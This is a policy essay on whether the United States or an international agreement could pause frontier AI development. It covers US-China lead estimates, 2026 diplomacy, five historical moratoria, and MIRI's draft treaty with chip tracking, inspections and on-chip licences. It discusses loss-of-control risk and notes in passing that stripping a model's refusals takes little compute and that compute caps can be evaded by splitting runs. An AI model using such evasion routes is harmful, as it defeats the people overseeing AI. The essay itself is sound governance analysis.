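One option is to limit what companies put into development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. At the Institute for Progress's rate for converting compute into lead time, giving up half of America's compute would eventually shorten the lead by about three months, and giving up three-quarters would shorten it by six and a half.

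That is a large loss, because Chinese companies, helped by copying, are only about six or seven months behind. A cut of three-quarters could erase the whole lead, though copying would help them less as they caught up. ChinaTalk's conclusion looks more reliable for moderate limits than for severe ones.

Chip controls could make up for some of the loss. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign datacenters that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters provide a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models. Losing all of that would put Chinese companies about two months further behind at the Institute for Progress's rate. (The six months in the title refer to a lead in compute, which is worth less than an equal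 lead in capability.) ChinaTalk also doubts that the department will enforce the rule.

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. Suppose American companies add six months to the wait, and following them saves Chinese companies six months. American models would then arrive six months later for both the public and the Chinese companies that copy them, so the gap between the best public models might hardly change. The gap between the two sides' in-house models might even widen.

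The benefit of longer delays depends on how much Chinese companies still learn from public models. If American companies' new defences against distillation work as well as early signs suggest, Chinese companies would already have lost much of that help, so delays would deprive them of less. OpenAI says its defences cut testers' success at recovering a model's hidden reasoning from 54% to under 1%. But ChinaTalk points out that customers can still see the actions a model takes, such as editing files and running tests. A Chinese company can train on those actions and check the resulting code automatically. It can also buy access through middlemen, some of whom sell their users' prompts and outputs as training data.

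China seems to have copied most in coding, where it is closest to catching up. This matters more than China's weakness in other subjects, because a model that programs well can help build its successor.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States does not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate AI. American companies would lose revenue, but not all of it would go to Chinese ones. Astral Codex Ten argues that the safety rules under discussion in 2025 are cheap, so they would hardly affect the race with China. Examples include publishing a safety policy and testing whether a model can hack critical infrastructure.

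Neither argument shows that the United States could stop completely and stay ahead. A company that gives up half its compute still advances, but one that stops training altogether stays where it is until somebody passes it. Delaying releases doesn't slow capability growth, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, so it does little to reduce the danger of an American company losing control of a model in-house.

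### Stopping first, then negotiating

The AI Futures Project accepts that China would eventually catch up and wants the United States to pause anyway. In the plan Lifland describes, the United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

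The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long safety work will take. Lifland reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. The group thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it sees no way to do this without China's cooperation.

Barnett and Scher likewise see a domestic halt as a "clear and costly signal" rather than a lasting solution, but they leave open whether the United States should go first or make other countries halt first.

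There would be little time for talks. On the Institute for Progress's figures, Chinese companies would move ahead in perhaps about a year. Recent diplomacy has been slow by comparison. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, and six months later their governments were still working out the details of a channel for reporting accidents. A halt might make the talks more urgent, but a treaty to stop development would be far harder to write than an agreement on such a channel.

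China might also have a reason to stall. The United States would resume development if China refused to negotiate, but slow talks could let Chinese companies catch up while American ones were paused. To prevent this, the United States could set a deadline or require China to pause early in the talks. The plan works better if Chinese leaders also fear losing control of AI, since they would then have something to lose if the talks failed.

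A country that stopped its own training runs would at least answer one Chinese suspicion. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told Global Times that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". But Amodei calls for both pacing and tighter chip controls on China, and Global Times' experts see the whole debate as an attempt to contain their country. If the United States tightened controls during a pause, it would gain time but make the pause less convincing as a signal.

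### What Washington and Beijing have said and done

So far, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI accidents and misuse, but not about slowing development. After the May meeting in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At the September summit in Washington, they agreed on a channel for AI incidents and further talks by November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

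Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that to prepare for the channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that current relations allow.

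At the end of that summit, Trump ruled out slowing down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him saying America is "not going to be putting on brakes" and leads by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". Most estimates give a shorter lead. If he were right, the United States could pause for longer than those estimates suggest without losing its lead, but he treats the lead as a reason not to pause.

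At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump conceded that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, but said, "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). He met Xi later that day, and Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi had made a narrower agreement with President Biden in 2024, that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Both agreements limit only how armies use AI, so companies can still develop it at full speed.

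Bessent also expects the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state agency Sputnik. That would be more useful for a later halt, because each side would learn how the other measures danger.

Chinese leaders have talked openly about losing control of AI. In the summer of 2026, Xi said that AI should be "always under human control" and called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. He told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

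When Amodei proposed pacing, China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) attribute this partly to China's fierce opposition to American containment. They think China's position may well change if Chinese companies start to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The ministry was more positive about dialogue with the United States on AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

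China might also restrict its companies for its own reasons. The consultancy Trivium China says Beijing is trying to balance competitiveness, security risk and controllability. Trivium also discusses reports that the commerce ministry has talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls that could change how Chinese companies publish model weights. Keeping weights private would slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but the companies could still train stronger models.

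### Third countries and companies that move

An American halt could also push development into countries that are not yet major AI powers. Computing work can easily cross borders. When the United States limited chip sales to China, Chinese companies rented chips in Southeast Asia instead. According to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. Brazil is setting up large datacenters for ByteDance and others.

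The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to those five countries, but companies can move their work again. Mint mentions Japan and Kazakhstan as possible places to rent chips. ChinaTalk points out that the rule does not cover datacenters in the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia.

American companies could try to escape a halt at home by moving abroad. Weights are much easier to send abroad than chips, and Barnett and Scher ask whether other countries could become serious competitors by getting weights from American developers. The United States would have some power to prevent this, because it can attach conditions to chips in foreign datacenters, as it did in the November rule. Under that rule, existing providers must obtain a licence within ninety days or face restrictions on future exports.

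The power that chip controls give America may not last. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that the restrictions could speed up China's move to its own chips and make that move harder to reverse. Chip controls could therefore give America more time during a halt in the next year or two, but make a later halt harder to enforce.

Some third countries might prefer to join a halt. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Shenzhen that the lack of global governance of AI was an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" for international frameworks. But a country that hosted a relocated company would gain jobs and influence, and a halt could fail if even one suitable country agreed to be a host.

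### How soon would anyone know?

Suppose the United States halted and China said it would do the same. The table gives rough estimates of how soon outsiders who couldn't inspect Chinese datacenters could see evidence that China had halted.

| Evidence | Earliest it could appear | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing announces a slowdown | Days | The companies may not have changed anything |
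| The government publishes limits on training | Weeks to months | It may not enforce them |
| Companies tell investors that training is delayed | Up to three months | They may be short of chips |
| Major new models stop appearing | Six months or more | Companies may be short of chips or keeping models in-house |
| Chinese models match the halted American ones but do not pass them | More than a year | Chinese companies may be struggling without a leader to copy |

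The slower signs of a halt take months to appear because outsiders have to wait for an expected release not to happen. Moonshot, for example, took nearly six months to go from Kimi K2.5 to Kimi K3, so the lack of a successor would not look unusual for at least that long. Chinese companies seem to release models soon after finishing them, which would make a halt easier to notice, but they could delay releases to hide their progress.

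Outsiders could easily mistake a chip shortage for restraint. In an investor call after the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late. If the United States had halted a month earlier, some people would have taken the slowdown as proof that China was following. To tell the difference, outsiders would have to know whether companies had chips they could have trained on but left unused.

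The strongest evidence from the models would therefore probably come after the American lead was gone. A government that wanted to halt first would need the other side to let it check much earlier, and Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent". Even the companies that support pacing have not yet agreed whether to measure it by a model's abilities or by the compute used to develop new ones.

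A smaller test may come when a Chinese company builds a model as good at hacking as Mythos. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* says that Mythos led the White House to effectively create a system for approving frontier models in advance, and asks whether Beijing will be similarly alarmed. If Beijing blocks or delays such a model, it will show that it can restrain its own companies when it sees a danger, even without an agreement. It might still let them train the next one, as the White House did after Mythos.

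## What did rivals do when one actor stopped in other fields?

No AI developer or government has yet stopped long enough to show how its rivals would respond, but actors in other fields have. Rivals joined the stop in two of the five cases below, once for seven months and once for almost three years. In a third case, a rival secretly expanded its work. In the other two, rivals carried on openly because nobody had shown that their products had the same fault.

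### Recombinant DNA, 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result in bacteria. One of them, Paul Berg of Stanford University, stopped before the others. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says a colleague warned him that DNA from the virus he was working with, which carries tumour genes, might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he put off further experiments. Other researchers pressed ahead quickly, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*.

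A joint appeal had much more effect. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists around the world to defer two types of experiment (*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). The first could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, said the risk was potential rather than demonstrated.

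Many scientists protested, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, says the moratorium was "universally observed". It lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California decided that the work should resume under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the guidelines in 1976. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and some required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

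Rivals had several reasons to comply. They gave up only two types of experiment for a short time, and some of the leading competitors had signed the letter. The NIH also paid for most of this research in the United States and could withhold funding, although Congress never passed a law on the subject.

Berg doubted that the same approach would settle later disputes, such as those over stem cells and genetically modified crops, partly because economic self-interest played a larger role in them. AI companies, which he did not discuss, have far more money at stake than the biologists of 1974 did.

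The feared danger also turned out to be small. According to Berg, scientists have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. The case is good evidence that competitors can pause together, but it cannot show that pausing prevents a disaster.

### Biological weapons, 1969

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, on the grounds that the weapons had little military use. Over the next three years, the United States destroyed its stocks while journalists watched.

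The Soviet Union instead set up a huge new programme to genetically engineer more effective germs (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. "At that very time," according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, it was beginning a "massive expansion". Outsiders learned little about the programme until one of its scientists defected in 1989.

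It is tempting to conclude that the Soviet Union took advantage of the American stop, but the dates do not show this. Zilinskas places the Soviet decision somewhere between 1969 and 1971, so officials may have begun planning before Nixon's announcement. He gives six reasons for the decision:

- The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme, dating from 1928.
- Its civilian biotechnology industry could provide cover.
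- Leading biologists wanted money for genetics and knew that a military purpose would get it.
- Soviet generals habitually copied new Western technology.
- They thought such weapons might be decisive in a war with the United States or China.
- The programme had a good chance of staying secret.

None of these depends on the United States having stopped. The biologists argued that the Soviet Union had to match American work, which they said was still going on. Soviet officials had reasons to believe this. The Soviet health minister complained that his 1972 tour of former American weapons laboratories was superficial, and the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued. The United States may have encouraged this mistaken belief. According to the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff, a Soviet general working for American intelligence told Moscow that a secret American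 programme had survived.

Some Soviet officials already doubted that biological weapons were useful, and Zilinskas thinks Nixon's decision to stop the American program might have strengthened their view. False reports about American research would then have made it easier to overrule these officials.

The Soviet programme also casts some doubt on the claim that everyone observed the 1974 moratorium, because outsiders could check only open research. Soviet scientists worked on making plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which is close to the first type of experiment on Berg's list. It is unclear whether they did any of this work during the seven-month moratorium.

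### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

At the end of March 1958, amid worldwide fear of radioactive fallout, the Soviet Union announced that it would unilaterally stop nuclear testing (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The United States and Britain kept testing that spring and summer, but the announcement put Washington under great political pressure. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the other two countries did the same. All three carried out last-minute tests in September and October before the joint moratorium began, so the Soviet Union's own stop lasted only about six months.

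The moratorium on nuclear tests lasted almost three years, while negotiators tried to turn it into a treaty. They mainly disagreed about how to detect cheating. Experts had concluded in 1958 that 170 monitoring posts could detect even small explosions in the atmosphere, but would miss some underground ones. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. It first asked for 20 visits a year, and President Kennedy was later willing to consider five or six, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not accept more than three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered the Soviet Union's relative weakness.

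On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin and under pressure from his own military, Khrushchev resumed nuclear testing. The Soviet government acknowledged that fallout was harmful but considered strengthening its defences more important, according to a statement quoted in Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023). Kennedy, quoted in Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*, said the Soviet Union had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation". The United States began testing underground two weeks later and in the atmosphere the following spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, compared with 231 atmospheric tests by them and Britain in the six years from 1953 to 1958.

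A single breach of the moratorium was enough to make Britain resume testing too, although it had little wish to. Its military and atomic scientists did not lobby strongly for tests, according to Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*. France had never joined the moratorium and tested its first bomb in 1960.

In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain eventually agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which were the easiest to detect, but not tests underground. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the superpowers went on developing weapons through underground tests. France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere for years.

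### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Less than five months earlier, 189 people had died when a Lion Air plane of the same model crashed in Indonesia. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, and regulators in Europe and many other places followed the next day. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, said it had no basis to ground the plane, then did so on 13 March. It cited new evidence from the crash site and satellite data suggesting that the two flights that crashed had behaved alike. American airlines could not fly the model again until late 2020, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until 2023.

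After regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, Airbus kept delivering planes and airlines kept flying older 737s, because none of those planes had the MCAS flight-control software in the form that caused the crashes. Airbus delivered 863 airliners in 2019 and Boeing 380, after almost equal numbers the year before. But Airbus already had years of orders to fill and could not expand its factories quickly, so it could not take over all of Boeing's business. Boeing kept building the MAX until January 2020 and parked the planes it could not deliver.

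Regulators could act so quickly because each had the legal power to keep the plane out of its own airspace, and anyone could see whether airlines obeyed. They also had two similar crashes as evidence. Once China and Europe had grounded the plane, a regulator that still let it fly would have taken much of the blame for a third crash.

### Cruise's robotaxis, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service in every city.

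Cruise's main rival, Waymo, kept operating on the same streets. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and had developed its own software, and nobody had shown that its cars would have dragged the pedestrian as Cruise's had. California let Waymo expand to Los Angeles in March 2024. By that August, it was providing over 100,000 paid rides a week, and by February 2026 over 400,000, in six American metropolitan areas. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox opened robotaxi services to some passengers in 2025.

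The suspension removed the risk from Cruise's cars, but robotaxis kept spreading. If Waymo's cars were much safer, that was a good result, as in the earlier example where one careless developer causes most of the danger. The suspension also gave other companies a reason to be open with regulators, since California had punished Cruise for its account of the accident as well as for its driving.

### How closely does AI resemble these cases?

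The table compares the five cases with frontier AI. "Shared fault" means that rivals' work carried the same danger.

| Case | Shared fault? | Could others see a breach? | Rival's gain from going on | Who had to agree? | Could an authority compel them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, as far as anyone knew | Only in open research | Scientific credit | A small research field | Partly, through funding |
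| Biological weapons | Yes | Hardly at all | A secret weapon of doubtful use | Mainly two states | No |
| Nuclear tests | Yes | Yes, except for some underground tests | Better weapons | Three states, with France outside | No |
| 737 MAX | No | Yes | More sales, limited by factories | National regulators | Yes, each in its own airspace |
| Cruise | Not shown | Yes, on public streets | A growing market | One state regulator | Yes |
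| Frontier AI | Partly | Releases yes, training much less | Very large profits and possibly military power | Several companies and at least two states | Within a country, but not worldwide |

Shutting down one AI model is most like grounding the Boeing 737 MAX, because a single decision can stop many copies of one design. The comparison is reassuring only if the fault is limited to that design. Tests suggest that AI models from different developers share some faults, so leaving other models running may be less safe than letting Airbus planes fly. An AI company can also take a rival's customers as fast as it can get the chips to serve them, whereas Airbus had to build more aircraft.

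Closing one AI company is more like suspending Cruise. A government can do it, and competitors would probably expand. If several competitors were equally dangerous, the closure would remove little of the total risk.

Like the biologists of 1974, many AI researchers have warned about their own field before the harm they fear has occurred. But no single funder pays for most AI research. The nearest equivalent might be the few companies that make advanced chips, since their governments can order them not to sell to particular customers.

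A halt to AI development by the United States and China would most resemble the nuclear test moratorium. Two rival powers would give up something of military value, with no authority above them and other countries outside the agreement. A state could also secretly prepare to resume, as Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of doing. An AI halt would be harder to verify, because a training run gives off no shock wave or fallout. If a country hid its training, the biological weapons case would be the better comparison, although a large datacenter is easier to find than a germ laboratory.

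Barnett and Scher warn that no historical analogy for a worldwide halt is perfect. Similar cases, they write, "often involve technology with modest short-term benefits". They expect AI, by contrast, to bring great economic and military advantages well before development has to stop. AI may also need more monitoring, they say, because the same chips have harmless uses that inspectors may struggle to tell from dangerous ones. They still take some encouragement from the Biological Weapons Convention and from the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But the Soviet weapons programme violated the convention, which makes the convention a weak precedent for a halt that a single breach could ruin.

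Nuclear testing is a partial exception to their warning, since governments considered new weapons very valuable. Even so, the countries that stopped testing kept the bombs they already had. A company that stopped developing AI could likewise keep selling its existing models, but it would lose customers as rivals released better ones.

### Why these five?

Anyone who picks historical cases already knows how they ended, and a different set of five could give a different impression. In 1939, for example, some physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic research so that Germany could not use it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its results, and the attempt soon collapsed. Time's *Doomsday* mentions it as the last attempt at self-policing before 1974. If this case replaced the recombinant DNA one, scientists would look much less able to restrain themselves.

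A list like this one may omit successes, because a technology that everyone quietly leaves alone rarely becomes a famous case. It may also omit failures that stayed secret. Until 1989, for example, most people outside the Soviet Union could have counted Nixon's decision and the convention that followed as a clear success.

Five cases are also too few to show which features matter most. For example, in both cases where an authority could compel everyone involved, the fault was confined to one company's product, as far as anyone knew. The cases therefore cannot show whether regulators would have acted as firmly if the whole industry had shared the fault and they had needed to ground every airliner.

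## What would an agreed worldwide halt require?

Few governments would stop AI development while a rival might be training models in secret, so a worldwide halt would need rules that inspectors could check. It would also have to cover nearly every country. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Most proposals would make a halt enforceable by controlling AI chips.

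### Why control chips?

Inspectors can count chips before a training run begins. Governments could instead test models and stop the dangerous ones, but a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of.

Very few companies make the chips used to train frontier AI. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. China has its own supply chain, but it is still small. Frontier training also takes thousands of chips, and each Nvidia H100 draws about 700 watts, so a large datacenter is hard to hide.

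Controlling chips works only while dangerous models need many of them, and the falling cost of training makes this less true every year.

### MIRI's draft agreement

A November 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues at MIRI includes the full text of a treaty. The United States and China would lead it, and a technical body would run the inspections. The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents, and its numbers are the team's best guesses.

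| Subject | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10^24 FLOP; needs approval above 10^22 |
| Further training of an older model | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Chip clusters | Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared, monitored facility |
| Registration | Governments list these clusters within 120 days and update the list every 90 days |
| Moving chips | 14 days' notice, and approval |
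| New chips | Tracked from the factory to a declared facility; AI chip factories that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making them |
| Suspected sites | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 times a year in each country |
| Duration | Unlimited; a country may leave after 12 months' notice |

The proposed limit on training compute is lower than what frontier models used in 2025. By the middle of that year, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and better methods would make models trained at the limit more capable.

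The cluster rule helps enforce the training limit, because training a banned model on a small unmonitored cluster would be slow. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

For a run between the two training thresholds, the developer would hand over its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an agreed list. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medicine.

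Companies could keep running their existing models, so inspectors would need to distinguish this from training. With current methods, chips exchange far more data during training, so connecting them with slow network cables would hinder training but still allow existing models to run. Inspectors could also measure power use and rerun samples of the declared work. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

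Scher and colleagues designed this system for 2025, when existing models didn't seem able to speed up AI research substantially. That assumption is now doubtful. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A halt that began now would have to stop people from using existing models to design better ones. Inspectors would need to know what people were using the models for, which is more intrusive than checking whether chips are being used for training.

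### Limits on research

The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, including methods for training across scattered sites and the design of faster AI chips. Each government would police its own researchers, but American and Chinese officials could interview them and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

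Many scientists would object to restricting research, and Scher and colleagues agree that it is "normally a bad idea". But they argue that if AI methods kept improving, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller computing clusters, and eventually home computers. Monitoring a few thousand specialists would intrude on far fewer people.

The harder problem is deciding which research to ban. The draft allows work on specific uses such as drug discovery, but a better way to train a drug-discovery model might also improve a chatbot. American courts might also reject such a ban. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. It then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the government can treat privately produced information as secret from the start.

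### Who would be in charge?

An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Both would have to agree to any decision, including an inspection of a suspected site, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Each could still use its own satellites and spies, and could treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, but the draft agreement gives neither the right to enter the other's buildings.

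The council could also amend the agreement without a vote by other members. Critics often object that such plans give the enforcer too much power. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei's plan for an American law spends pages on aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. His objection applies even more strongly to a council of two governments with authority over chips worldwide.

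Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the monitoring, but think the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That answer will persuade only readers who expect someone to build such a system soon. The two vetoes would help the United States and China restrain each other, but would do little to protect other countries, or citizens whose own government misused the monitoring.

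If a country broke the rules, the council could order more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. The draft allows sabotage and military force as a last resort.

The agreement has no end date. Members might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over many years and governments had strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt could reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

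A country that left the agreement would have to give up or destroy its large computing clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, but a government leaving to build superintelligence would probably refuse. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

The draft gives reluctant countries a reason to join, because generally only members could buy AI chips. Since the United States and China have so far agreed only to talk, Scher and colleagues suggest reaching the agreement in stages. The two governments could start by exchanging confidential lists of datacenters and giving notice of large training runs, then test ways of checking chips before accepting any limits.

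### How would anyone find a secret project?

The table combines the draft's timetable for registering clusters with the time each would take to reach the training limit. The last column lists the evidence most useful to foreign inspectors.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have registered all such clusters | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
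| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Chip sales, smuggling investigations, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Chip sales, smuggling investigations, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Chip sales, smuggling investigations, whistleblowers |

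Large datacenters are the easiest to find because they need substations and heavy transmission lines and give off heat that satellites can detect. A government might hide one inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every smelter.

Satellites are much less useful for finding 1,000 chips and no help in finding 100. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. To find a cluster that small, investigators would have to trace who bought the chips or hear from someone who worked with them. The draft would offer such informants asylum abroad. Sales records will miss some chips, because smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025.

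The timetable allows little delay. A 1,000-chip cluster that investigators missed on day 10 could reach the training limit two days later. But a model trained to that limit would still have used less compute than DeepSeek-V3. The same cluster would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP. That would give investigators much longer to find it, unless better methods made so much compute unnecessary.

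A project that combined many small clusters would be more worrying. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape monitoring, would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. If they worked together without losing speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week. Linking them this way would break the agreement, but satellite images would show nothing unusual. Slow internet connections used to make such training impractical. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites work at Google DeepMind that achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required.

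Detection would also be weak inside military and intelligence facilities, where the draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access. It would be weakest for a few researchers using ordinary computers to look for a new kind of AI that needs little computing power. Scher and colleagues admit that intelligence agencies might not notice such a group.

### The models people already have

Nobody can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so Scher and colleagues would ban further training above 10^23 FLOP to limit how much people can improve them.

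That limit would still permit a good deal of adaptation, which typically takes less than 1% of a model's original training compute. Removing a model's refusals usually takes far less. For DeepSeek-V3, 1% would be 3 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the banned level. The developer would need approval for a run of that size, but someone who ignored that rule could finish it in about three weeks on 16 H100s.

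A worldwide halt could prevent much stronger open-weight models, but existing ones would remain available. A halt in mid-2025 would have left the public with DeepSeek-V3 and its contemporaries, whereas a halt now would leave the much more capable Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Inspectors could limit how many copies people ran, since large-scale use needs large clusters, but they couldn't control what someone did with one server.

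### Putting the limit inside the chip

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposed a "Compute Pause Button" in June 2025. It would use export controls, a chip registry and identity checks on cloud customers, much as MIRI's agreement would track chips. The main difference is that it would rely more on the chips themselves to enforce the limit, in several ways:

- **Licences.** A chip would do a fixed amount of work and then stop until its owner obtained a new licence. Manufacturers could add this to existing chips through a software update within about a year, but a skilled attacker might disable it or forge a licence.
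- **Built-in compute caps.** A sealed module would count a chip's calculations and stop a run that exceeded the limit. It would be harder to tamper with, but needs several years of research, and a developer might still evade it by splitting one run into many.
- **Limits on connections.** Only a certain number of chips could work together at full speed. This could be ready in less than a year, but better methods for training across scattered sites are making it less effective.
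- **Locked weights.** Chips would encrypt a model's weights so that nobody could use it outside an approved environment without permission. This would take one to five years to develop and wouldn't stop the original developer from misusing the model internally.

A licensing system is the closest thing to an off switch for AI development, because an authority could refuse new licences and the chips would stop when their existing ones expired. It would need fewer foreign inspectors in datacenters, but it would give whoever issued the licences enormous power. Scher and colleagues don't rely on such mechanisms yet, because owners could refuse the software update and a government could probably defeat the security of current chips. They think chips that can withstand covert tampering by a state are two to five years away.

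None of the pause button's mechanisms limits research, so the falling cost of training would weaken it faster than MIRI's agreement.

### A shorter pause and a slow climb

The AI Futures Project also wants a deal with China, but one that would let AI keep improving under supervision. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents this "Plan A" as a story about how the next fourteen years could go. In the story, according to the Japanese site ITmedia's *US-China agreement needed to avoid ruin from AI*, the US and China agree in 2029 to pause new models while existing ones keep running. Most other countries join by 2030. AI is then allowed to improve to the level of the best human experts, where it stays until about 2040 while researchers learn to make stronger systems safe.

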